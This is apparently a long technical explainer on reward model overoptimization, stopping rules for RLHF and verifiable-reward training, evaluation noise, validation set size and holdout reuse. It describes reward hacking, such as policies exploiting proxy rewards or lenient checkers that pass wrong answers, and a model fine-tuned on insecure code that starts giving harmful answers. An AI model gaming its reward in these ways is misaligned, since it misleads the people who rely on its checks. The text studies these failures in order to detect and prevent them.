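Researchers had noticed overoptimization before 2022, but measuring it carefully would have taken a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion weights, and defined its scores as the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and used 90% of them to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold reward.

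They used two methods of optimisation, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. Only reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights.

To compare runs, they measured how far the answers had moved from those of the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a policy π from its starting point π₀ is:

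KL = the average of ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) over answers y written by π

It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. If the trained policy makes each of its answers 20 times as likely as the starting model did, the KL divergence is ln 20, or about 3. For best-of-n sampling, it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward, measured from its starting value, closely followed these curves:

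best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly further optimisation counteracts that rise.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, which is zero when ln d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). Some invented constants show what this means:

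| Method | α | β | d at the peak | KL at the peak | Gold reward at the peak | KL where the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 16 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.40 | 4.48 | 20 | 1.79 | 148 |

In the best-of-n example, the best number of answers to sample is about 147. Sampling 22,000 would lower the gold reward to 0.75, even though the selected answers would have higher proxy scores.

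In reinforcement learning, the gold reward falls back to its starting value when the distance d reaches e ≈ 2.7 times its value at the peak, whatever the constants. Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d, its square root, grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If the gold reward peaks at step 1,000, it should be back at its starting value near step 2,700.

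The peak's position is sensitive to β. Lowering β from 0.40 to 0.36 moves the peak from a KL of 20 to 35. But the curve is flat near the top, so with β = 0.40, a developer who stopped at 35 would lose less than 5% of the best gold reward.

### How far the curves can be trusted

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then accurately predicted results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable near the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

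Larger proxies had a smaller β and so could withstand more optimisation. More preference data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Policy size hardly mattered, as policies with 1.2 and 6 billion weights reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL. KL is therefore a promising basis for a stopping rule, at least while the proxy and the training method stay the same. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation, so a KL limit set for one method does not work for the other.

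Developers commonly subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as early stopping. The gold reward settled earlier but was no higher at any given KL. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

They also considered why the gold reward falls instead of levelling off. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both vary normally with equal variance. An answer that scores two points above average on the proxy is then, on average, one point above average on the gold reward. Half the gain in proxy score is wasted, but further optimisation doesn't lower the gold reward on average, so noise of this kind gives no reason to stop. The fall probably comes from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers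 were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

The experiment does not measure how human judgements differ from what people want, because its gold reward comes from a model. People can, for example, prefer an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues add that their policies were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for policies that are.

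### Several reward models instead of one

Reward models that make different mistakes are harder for a policy to exploit all at once. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

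Suppose the five models score an answer 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 5.0. The mean is 2.6, so the one high score still makes the answer look good. The lowest score is 1.9, and the mean minus half the variance is 1.88. With either of these as the reward, the policy gains almost nothing from the fifth model's error.

Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters and, in some experiments, reversed 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between people. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the two cautious combinations showed no overoptimization, but the mean showed some when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious combinations reduced overoptimization but did not remove it. Adding a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) prevented it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a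 weight of 0.2, which substantially lowered the final gold reward.

An ensemble therefore allows longer training, but it does not remove the need to decide when to stop. Its members learn from the same comparisons, so they may all learn to reward apologies or long answers, in which case even the lowest of their five scores is too high.

Training without a reward model does not avoid overoptimization. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the human comparisons, making preferred answers more likely relative to the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues studied overoptimization in such methods in 2024. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that DPO and related methods get worse at high KL much as training on a reward model does.

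### Fresh preferences between rounds

Developers can also stop, collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers, and train a new reward model before continuing. The new reward model then learns from the kind of answers it will score next.

Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that splitting a total distance d equally across k rounds, with α and β unchanged, raises the final gold reward by βd ln k. The second round adds 0.69βd and the fourth only 0.29βd, so returns diminish even under these favourable assumptions.

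Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF using a policy with 410 million weights and a gold reward model with 7 billion. In each round, they gathered preferences on 1,000 instructions and trained the policy for 6,000 steps. They measured proxy and gold rewards on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps, and repeated most experiments with eight random seeds.

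In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 and fell below zero, but by the fourth round it stayed positive even at high KL. Overoptimization decreased each round but never disappeared, and for most methods the gains levelled off after about three rounds. The best results came from training each new reward model on the preferences from all rounds so far and restarting the policy from the original fine-tuned model.

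Stopping late did lasting damage if the next round continued from the overoptimized policy. The policy then overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, even with newer reward models. Averaging its weights with those of its starting point generally helped, but the worst runs still did not recover. A developer who plans to continue from the latest policy should therefore stop each round early, or at least keep a checkpoint from before the peak.

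### Rewards that a program can check

For mathematics and code, a program can often replace the reward model, by comparing an answer with a known solution or running code against tests. Overoptimization can still occur if the program accepts wrong answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse the case of a checker that accepts every correct answer and some incorrect ones. If p is the share of answers it accepts, and q is the share of those that are wrong, then:

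reward = p, correctness = p(1 − q)

Suppose p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 0.9, while q rises from 0.30 to 0.45 and then to 0.70. The reward improves throughout, but correctness rises from 0.35 to 0.39 and then falls to 0.27.

Whether correctness peaks during training depends on the share of accepted answers that are wrong at the start. In Moya and colleagues' simulations, correctness kept improving when that share was 10%. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell. At 50%, it fell from the beginning, so it was best not to train at all.

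They also trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two right and the rest wrong. After 20 rounds, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. They designed the task to encourage this failure, so the figures are weak evidence of how common it is in practice.

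In general, a stopping rule cannot rely on the training record to show that some accepted answers are wrong. The checker treats right and wrong accepted answers alike, so the rewards, the policy's probabilities and the weight updates would be the same if every accepted answer were correct. Moya and colleagues prove that no method using this record alone can determine whether all the accepted answers are correct. When they audited a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, the model answered 95.2% of the test prompts correctly. A developer could also use audits on held-out prompts to decide when to stop, without changing the training.

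*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights against deliberately weakened checkers, with an exact checker as the independent measure. The exact checker scored every answer, so the gap between the proxy reward and the true reward was visible at each step. In every repetition, training against one overly generous checker led to a lower true reward than training on the exact reward, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

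A signal can sometimes work without an outside judge. In the rubric experiment, Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely those answers were under the same policy without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. This result is encouraging for developers who cannot afford a panel, but the proof by Moya and colleagues suggests that no such signal can come with a guarantee.

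### Stopping before the worst case

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule for developers who know a limit on how wrong the proxy can be. The rule needs no judge during training.

A policy can be described by a list, η, of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Its expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that situation. A reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of possible η, and the angle between two such directions measures how much the reward functions disagree. If the angle is zero, they rank all policies in the same order.

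The possible policies fill a region with flat sides. Starting inside it, training can at first move straight in the direction of the proxy reward, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two rewards' directions is below 90°. When training reaches a side of the region, it has to continue along that side in a direction that still raises the proxy. Moving in this new direction may lower the true reward.

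Suppose the developer knows that the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ. The rule is to stop at the first policy πᵢ whose next update satisfies:

(J(πᵢ₊₁) − J(πᵢ)) / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin θ · ‖R‖

J is the expected proxy reward, and the double bars stand for length. R is the list of proxy rewards, without any part that is the same for all policies. The left side is the proxy gain per unit of change in the policy.

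The sine comes from geometry. If an update points at an angle φ from the proxy, the proxy gain per unit of change is ‖R‖ cos φ. The true reward can be up to θ away from the proxy, so its angle from the update can be as large as φ + θ. The update lowers the true reward if that angle exceeds 90°. The update is therefore safe for every possible true reward as long as φ is at most 90° − θ, which is the same as cos φ ≥ sin θ.

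For example, suppose the proxy has length 1 and θ = 30°, so the threshold is 0.5. If successive updates gain 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 per unit of change, training stops after the third. Stopping there avoids a possible loss but also forgoes a possible gain. The fourth update points 73° away from the proxy. In the worst case, the true reward is 103° away from that update and would fall by 0.22 per unit of change. In the best case, it is 43° away and would rise by 0.74.

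If the gain per unit of change never increases from one update to the next, the rule also picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward along the training path. Otherwise, it still prevents a fall but may stop at a worse point.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random problems with up to 512 situations. When they trained without the rule, the true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of experiments, so stopping early could not have helped in the rest. The true reward never fell when they used the rule, but the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The losses tended to be smaller when the angle was small.

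The guarantee can fail if θ is set below the real angle. With θ set at 15° in the example, the threshold would be 0.26 and training would continue through the fourth update. If the real angle were 30°, the true reward could then fall, in the worst case by as much as with no rule at all. Setting θ too high is safe but ends training sooner than necessary. The researchers could calculate the angle in these experiments because they built each proxy from the true reward. A developer with a learned reward has to estimate it, perhaps from expert judgements.

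The method is also harder to apply to language models, because each possible sequence of preceding text is a separate situation and a developer could only estimate η from samples. Karwowski and colleagues expect this to take a lot of computation and give noisy estimates. They recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall in the true reward is essential.

### Choosing a stopping signal

| Signal | What the developer needs | When training stops | Main weakness |
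|---|---|---|---|
| KL budget | The starting model and a limit from earlier runs | KL reaches the limit | The right limit changes with the reward model and the training method |
| Independent judge | New judgements of held-out answers at every check | The judge's score stops improving | The judge may be noisy, costly or wrong in the same way as the proxy |
| Worst-case bound | A limit θ on the proxy's error and an estimate of how behaviour has changed | The proxy gain per unit of change is too small | It loses reward, and fails if θ is too low |

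For a language model, an independent judge is usually the best choice, because it is the only one of these signals that directly measures whether the answers are improving. Developers can apply an ordinary patience rule to its scores. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a similar rule in *EvalStop* for cloud services that train many models at once. The service ends a run after a set number of successive falls in an evaluation score, frees the hardware and keeps the best checkpoint. They tested it only in a simulator, so it is not yet clear how well it would handle real scores.

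The judge must use different criteria from the training reward, as well as being a different model. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained on medical questions with the stronger checker, panel judges using the rubric preferred the final model to the starting model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the starting model on 78.4%. A panel that used only the rubric would therefore have let the training continue. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate, and 90% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should contain.

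A KL budget takes almost no effort to monitor, but the developer first has to find the right limit. They can do this by letting one run continue past its peak while a trusted judge scores the checkpoints. The KL at the peak can then serve as a limit for later runs with the same reward model and training method, and confirming that it still fits takes fewer judgements than finding it did. If the reward model changes, the developer has to find a new limit.

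The judge's scores must also stay out of the reward, since a judge that training maximises becomes another proxy.

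## How far can a small held-out set be trusted?

An independent judge takes time or money to run, so developers often score only a few dozen or a few hundred answers at each check. If a model's true pass rate is p and the developer draws n prompts independently, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model's true pass rate is 80%, the standard error of its measured pass rate is 5.7 percentage points with 50 prompts and 1.3 with 1,000. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts. About 95% of measurements fall within two standard errors of the true rate. LIMA used 50 prompts to choose its checkpoints, and with that many, a model whose true pass rate is 80% can easily score 70% or 90%.

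The formula assumes that each prompt adds independent evidence. Four paraphrases of each of 50 questions give less evidence than 200 separate questions, because a model that fails one version will often fail the others. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore treats a question's paraphrases as one unit when it estimates the error. It also cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors that are 40–60% too small.

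### Comparing checkpoints on the same prompts

To choose between two checkpoints, a developer needs only the difference between their scores, which is less noisy if both answer the same prompts. A hard set of prompts lowers both scores, and most of that effect cancels. Let b be the share of prompts that only the new checkpoint gets right, and c the share that only the old one gets right. The standard error of the difference is then:

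√((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

Suppose the old checkpoint passes 80% of 200 prompts and the new one passes 84%. If each were tested on a separate set of 200 prompts, the standard error of the difference would be 3.8 points, so the 4-point gain could easily be chance. If both were tested on the same 200 prompts, the new checkpoint might fix 12 failures and introduce 4. The standard error would then be 2.0 points, half the gain. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises developers to report these paired differences along with the individual scores.

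### More answers or more prompts?

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same checkpoint can pass a prompt once and fail it the next time. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) reports that scores from repeated evaluations of fixed checkpoints had standard deviations of 0.5 to 5.6 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this variation prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the choice of prompts.

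Sampling k answers to each prompt divides the variance from prediction noise by k, but does not reduce the variance from the choice of prompts. The table assumes a pass rate of 80%, with each source contributing half the variance of a single result.

| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 5.7 points |
| 50 | 10 | 4.2 points |
| 50 | No limit | 4.0 points |
| 500 | 1 | 1.8 points |

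Ten answers to each of 50 prompts take as much computation as one answer to each of 500, but leave more than twice the error. Repeated answers are more useful for comparing neighbouring checkpoints on the same prompts, because sharing prompts cancels most of the data noise and the remaining noise is mostly prediction noise.

Scores also jump between checkpoints because the weights keep changing. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open language model, measured this on the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier model with 13 billion weights. On yes-or-no benchmarks, models often swung between giving mostly the more common answer and mostly the rarer one. The developers dropped some of these benchmarks and, where they could, replaced 1,000-question subsets of others with the full sets. According to *Signal and Noise* (2025), benchmarks that are noisy from one checkpoint to the next also tend to vary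 more between random seeds, so a developer can spot an unreliable benchmark from a single run.

### Why the best score is too high

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest of several noisy scores favours lucky checkpoints. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true pass rate of 80%, and their errors on 50 prompts are independent. Each score then has a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points. The highest of ten independent values from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score has a selection bias of about 1.54 × 5.7 = 8.7 points, and the developer sees a pass rate of nearly 89% on average.

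Neighbouring checkpoints make many of the same mistakes, which shrinks the bias. An easy set of prompts raises all their scores together, so none gains an advantage. If the errors in any two scores have a correlation of ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.8, it falls from 8.7 points to 3.9.

When all the checkpoints are equally good, only the reported score is wrong, and a fresh test set corrects it. When they differ, noise can also lead the developer to choose the wrong one. Suppose their true pass rates vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and their scores have independent errors. A perfect choice would be about 4.6 points better than the average checkpoint. The checkpoint that scores highest on 50 prompts appears about 9.9 points better than average but is only 2.2 points better. Testing it on fresh prompts would show that the gain was small, but not which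 checkpoint was better. With 1,000 prompts, the highest scorer appears 5.0 points better than average and is actually 4.3 points better.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a report on reinforcement learning for language models, describes choosing checkpoints by their accuracy on 36 questions. At an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error on that many questions is about 16 points either way. With 500 samples, the peaks shrank by 7–11 points, and the gaps between neighbouring checkpoints turned out to be smaller than the noise. Even on the larger evaluation, one model scored 30.8% the first time and about 23.1% later. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large with 500 samples, so the evaluation procedure had probably changed as well.

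### How uncertain is the stopping point?

Accuracy usually changes slowly around its peak, which makes the peak hard to locate. Suppose accuracy is 1 point below its best at 100 steps from the peak and 4 points below at 200 steps. If the measured difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of 2 points, a checkpoint 200 steps from the peak is only two standard errors worse, so the developer knows the best step only to within about 200 steps either way.

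Accuracy varies little over those steps. But if harmful answers rise from 1% to 4% over them, a checkpoint chosen by accuracy could have a harmful-answer rate anywhere in that range.

Noise can also trigger a patience rule. If the true score rises by 1 point per check and one checkpoint scores 4 points too high by luck, the expected score takes four more checks to reach that level, so a patience of 3 may end the run while the model is still improving.

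A small validation set can also fail to stop a run. Mahsereci, Balles and colleagues trained a classifier on 140 descriptions of breast-tumour cells and used 60 more for validation (*Early Stopping without a Validation Set*, 2017). The validation loss fell throughout the run, so there was never a rise to signal that training should stop.

### Failures too rare to see

Standard errors are unreliable for rare failures. If no answer in a sample is harmful, the formula gives an error of zero, even though the sample doesn't prove that the model is safe. A better approach is to find the highest true failure rate, p, that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures in n answers. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n.

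| Prompts, none with a failure | Upper limit on the true rate, 95% confidence | Chance of seeing no failure if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

A model that gives no harmful answers on 300 prompts could still answer 1% of similar prompts harmfully. At that rate, it would give 10,000 harmful answers to a million prompts.

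A stopping rule based on such failures can miss a large relative increase in their rate. If the rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, the expected number of failures in 300 prompts rises from 0.3 to 3. Waiting for a statistically significant rise delays stopping further. If a model fails on none of 300 prompts before fine-tuning, it has to fail on six of 300 afterwards, a measured rate of 2%, for the difference to be significant in the usual two-sided test. A rise that is not statistically significant is therefore weak evidence that a model has not become misaligned.

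Choosing among checkpoints weakens the limit further. If ten checkpoints each have a true failure rate of 1% and independent results on 300 prompts, there is a 40% chance that at least one shows no failures. The chance is smaller if the checkpoints tend to fail on the same prompts. A developer who picks a checkpoint because it showed no failures can no longer claim 95% confidence that its rate is below 1%.

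The limit also assumes that the judge detects every failure. If it misses half of them, finding no failures in 300 prompts is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 2%, instead of 1%.

### How much data should be held out?

A larger validation set gives a more reliable signal but leaves less data for training. Amari, Murata and colleagues, in *Statistical Theory of Overtraining*, worked out the best division for a network with m weights and a very large number of examples, t. They assume that some setting of the weights describes the data exactly, and that training approaches its final weights from a random direction. If the developer holds out a share v of the examples, the expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by:

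(2m − 1) / (4(1 − v)t) + 1 / (4vt)

The first term grows as the training set shrinks, and the second grows as the validation set becomes too small to show when to stop. For large networks, the sum is lowest when the held-out fraction v is about 1/√(2m), where m is the number of weights. With 100 weights, this means holding out about 7% of the examples.

But under these assumptions, training to the end on all the data does better still, with an excess loss of m/(2t). With 100 weights, early stopping increases this excess by 14% at the best split, 27% if the developer holds out a fifth of the data, and 51% with a third held out.

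Even a developer who knew the best moment to stop would gain very little, about as much as from removing half a weight from the network. The path to the final weights passes a better point in only half of all cases. Even then, in a space with many dimensions, the path is usually almost perpendicular to the line between the final weights and the true ones, so the best point on the path is hardly closer to the true weights than the end is.

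In simulations with a network of 108 weights, this held above about 30 examples per weight, or roughly 3,200 examples. With fewer examples, early stopping improved the results considerably, and the formula still gave a good estimate of the best split.

Language models are fine-tuned on far too few examples for early stopping to be useless. A model with 7 billion weights would need 210 billion examples to reach that point. The formula for the validation split also stops making sense at this scale, since it would hold out one example in 118,000 and leave most fine-tuning sets with no validation data.

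A more useful approach is to decide what difference the validation set must detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% level, a paired comparison needs about:

n = 7.84 × (b + c − (b − c)²) / (b − c)²

If two checkpoints disagree on 8% of prompts, detecting a difference of 4 points takes about 380 prompts, and detecting 2 points takes about 1,560. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* includes a formula for calculating how many prompts are needed. Prompts that test for harmful answers or over-refusal often come from outside the fine-tuning data, so adding more doesn't necessarily reduce the training set, though they still have to be written, answered and judged.

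### Getting more out of the same examples

Cross-validation lets the developer use every example to decide when to stop. The developer divides the data into, say, five parts, trains five times with a different part held out each time, and averages the validation curves. With 200 examples, the average is based on all 200 instead of 40. At a pass rate of 80%, the standard error falls from 6.3 points to roughly 2.8, though the five models share much of their training data, so their errors are not fully independent. The developer can then train on all the data for the length of time that worked best on average.

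This takes about six training runs instead of one, which is infeasible for pretraining but may be practical for a short fine-tune on a few hundred examples. The five runs may still have different best stopping times, and the final run has no validation set because it trains on all the data.

When scores are too close to separate reliably, a developer can use the one-standard-error rule, which selects the earliest checkpoint within one standard error of the best score. This makes sense if further training is likely to do damage that the score does not measure. But with 50 prompts and a best score of 88%, the rule could select a checkpoint at 84%, and much of that gap may be real. It is better to use the standard error of the paired difference between checkpoints, which is usually smaller. The rule also does not make the scores more accurate, and it will tend to stop training too early when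 longer training is better.

Averaging results over neighbouring checkpoints reduces noise. In one example, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports a difference between two models of 1.7 standard errors with one prediction per question. Averaging each question's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised that to 3.5, turning borderline evidence into clear evidence. This reduces prediction noise but not data noise, because the prompts are the same at every checkpoint. Averaging can also hide a sudden change. If harmful answers jump from 0% to 5% at the latest of five checkpoints, the average is only 1%.

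Developers can also put validation examples back into training. Prechelt's version does this after choosing a stopping time. In *Train on Validation*, Tennenholtz, Zahavy and Mannor (2018) propose adding each validation example to the training set with probability p, while still using the whole validation set to choose a model. They prove that the choice should stay the same for stable methods, whose results hardly depend on any single example, but only if p is about one divided by the size of the validation set, which adds about one example to training on average.

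In one of their experiments, a classifier labelled each handwritten digit by its nearest neighbours among 50,000 training pictures, and they used 10,000 other pictures to choose the number of neighbours. Adding up to half of these 10,000 to the training set did not change the number chosen and raised test performance by 0.7%. With a neural network for photographs, the gain was 1.1 percentage points.

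This method is safer for choosing a number of neighbours than for choosing a stopping time. A network that trains on some of its validation examples can memorise them, doing better on them the longer it trains. Choosing the stopping time by validation score would then tend to make training run too long, which is the mistake the validation set is supposed to prevent.

### Stopping without a validation set

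Some methods avoid the split altogether and look for a stopping signal in the training run itself. Mahsereci and colleagues use the gradient, the list of slopes that determines how each weight moves. Every training example gives a slightly different gradient. Even if the true average slope for a weight were zero, its average over M examples would vary around zero with variance Σ̂ₖ/M, where Σ̂ₖ is the variance between examples for weight k. With D weights and measured slopes gₖ, their rule stops training when:

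1 − (M/D) · Σₖ (gₖ² / Σ̂ₖ) > 0

With 100 examples and a variance of 4, for instance, chance alone produces slopes of about 0.2. A slope of 0.5 suggests that the examples still point in a common direction, while a slope of 0.1 looks like noise. The rule averages this comparison over all the weights.

On the breast-tumour data, where the validation loss had given no stopping point, this rule allowed training on all 200 examples and stopped it at a reasonable time. The resulting test loss was lower than at any point in the 140-example run. With handwritten digits and a validation set of 10,000, the advantage mostly disappeared. Mahsereci and colleagues found that their rule did at least as well as validation in three runs that used small batches. In a run that used the whole training set at every step, the rule stopped training too early, with a test loss of 0.12 instead of 0.09.

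The stopping rule assumes that the model will generalize better at some point before training loss reaches its minimum. With starting weights chosen so that the model could not overfit, the rule still stopped the run and left the model undertrained. None of the experiments used a language model.

GradES, which Wen and colleagues compared with ordinary early stopping, adds up the absolute changes in a weight matrix's gradient from one step to the next and freezes the matrix once the total falls below a threshold. It does not estimate noise. In nine of ten comparisons on language models, its average accuracy was within 0.3 points of ordinary early stopping's, and in the tenth it was 0.84 points higher. GradES avoids the long validation checks, but its threshold needs manual tuning, and a developer who tunes it by comparing scores is still using validation data. Wen and colleagues used thresholds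 from 0.0012 to 6.4, depending on the model and the type of fine-tuning.

The method also needs a grace period, because gradients are small at the start of training too. Without it, training ended immediately. In the main experiments, the grace period covered about half the run. Gradients also shrank as the learning rate fell, so part of the signal may reflect the learning rate schedule instead of what the model has learned.

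Evidence from other kinds of model is also mixed. *ScoreStop* (2026) tested a gradient-based stopping rule on models that add decision trees one at a time. The rule was competitive with loss-based rules that had a short patience, but usually did worse than those with a long patience.

Weight drift is another possible stopping signal. *TopoTuner* (Erol, Hariprashad and colleagues, 2026) treats the rows of a weight matrix as points in space and summarises how they join into clusters as the distance allowed between neighbours grows. After each epoch, it measures the distance between this summary and the pretrained model's. Training stops when the change in that distance since the previous epoch, as a share of the first epoch's change, falls below a threshold. If the distances after the first three epochs are 1.00, 1.20 and 1.24, the second and third changes are 0.20 and 0.04 of the first, so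 a threshold of 0.05 stops training after the third epoch.

In most of their six-epoch runs, this rule would have stopped training after two or three epochs, with accuracy close to its final value. The stopping point again depends on the threshold. On one sentiment task, raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.15 moved the stop for one model from the third epoch to the second. Low drift also shows only that the weights have settled, which can happen well after the model was at its best.

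In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model write its own mathematics questions and learn from its own answers for 15 rounds. Held-out accuracy peaked in round 4 and then declined. Four internal signals fluctuated without showing the decline: the variance of the rewards, the randomness of the model's choices and two measures of variety in its text.

Wang and colleagues propose a different signal. They train a small language model on one round's questions and answers, then measure how much harder it finds the next round's questions and answers to predict. This difference reached zero in round 3, just before accuracy peaked. Their rule stops training when the difference stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row. But they needed held-out accuracy to show that the signal worked, and a developer would need it again to check the signal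 on a new task.

Validation-free signals can show that gradients from different training examples no longer point in a similar direction, that the weights have settled, or that new data resemble old data, but not how the model behaves on prompts unlike its training data. If every example in a fine-tuning set teaches the model to write insecure code, the gradients are aligned and a noise-based rule lets training continue, even if the model has begun to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. A few hundred held-out questions would miss the earliest of those answers but could reveal the problem once they became common.

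## What happens when the same held-out set is used many times?

Developers usually use a held-out set for more than one decision. They choose a checkpoint with it, change the training data or the learning rate, train again, and score the new model on the same examples. The harm from this reuse depends partly on how many models they score, but much more on whether earlier scores influence later models.

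### Models chosen in advance

Suppose a developer has T finished models and wants every score on n held-out examples to be within ε of the model's true performance. For one model, chosen without looking at those examples, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a larger error to 2·exp(−2nε²). With T models, the chance that at least one score is that far off is at most T times as large. This is the union bound. Setting it equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for n gives:

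n ≥ ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²)

To keep the error within 2 points with 95% confidence (ε = 0.02, δ = 0.05), a developer needs about 4,600 examples for one model, 10,400 for 100 models and 16,100 for 10,000 models. The formula gives cautious estimates because it holds for any pass rate. At a pass rate of 80%, the standard error suggests that 1,600 examples are enough for one model. The number of examples needed grows slowly with the number of models compared, provided that the developer chose all the models in advance.

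### When earlier scores shape later models

In adaptive reuse, the developer has no fixed list of models, because each new model depends on how the last one scored. Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter*, deal with this by counting every model the developer might have built. Suppose that after each test the developer sees only one of five signals, which shows roughly how far apart the validation and test accuracy are. Each signal could lead to a different next model, so starting from an existing model there are 5 possible models after one test, 25 after two, and 5^T after T tests.

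The union bound has to cover all of these, although the developer builds only T of them. Since ln(5^T) = T · ln 5, the number of examples now grows in proportion to T instead of its logarithm. With the same ε and δ as before, the formulas give:

| New models | All chosen in advance | Each depends on earlier signals | A fresh test set for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7,500 | 25,000 | 75,000 |
| 100 | 10,400 | 206,000 | 1,037,000 |

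An exact score reveals more than five signals do because it can take thousands of values. With so many branches, this counting argument requires even more examples than fresh test sets would. These sample sizes are enough to protect against any developer, even one trying to fool the test, so an ordinary developer may need far fewer examples.

### How random labels become predictable

An experiment by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, shows how an honest developer can be misled. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label of −1 or 1. No classifier can be right more than half the time on such data. Their imaginary analyst then followed a reasonable-looking procedure:

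1. Measure how strongly each feature correlates with the label in both sets.
2. Keep the features whose two correlations have the same sign and are both at least 0.01 in size, which is one standard deviation.
3. Take the 500 of these with the strongest training correlations and add them up, each with the sign of its correlation, to predict the label.

The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the training set and the held-out set, but 50% on fresh data.

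Chance alone explains the result. About one feature in 20 passes the second step by luck, which leaves roughly 500. Their correlation with the label in the held-out set averages about 0.015, so a single feature would predict the label correctly only 50.6% of the time. But the analyst kept only features whose chance correlations had the same sign in both sets, so their small advantages add up when combined. Cross-validation would not help, because the analyst would still choose the features and test the classifier on the same data.

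Similarly, a developer might try hundreds of small changes to the training data, keep each one that slightly raises the validation score, and then combine them. Many of the changes may do nothing, yet the combined model will score well on that validation set.

### Thresholdout

Developers can reuse a held-out set more safely if they learn less from it each time. Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that stands between the developer and the held-out data. The developer submits a question, such as a model's accuracy, and the algorithm follows these steps:

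1. Compute the average on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. If they differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, return the training average.
3. Otherwise, return the held-out average plus random noise, and subtract one from a budget B.
4. Stop answering when the budget is used up.

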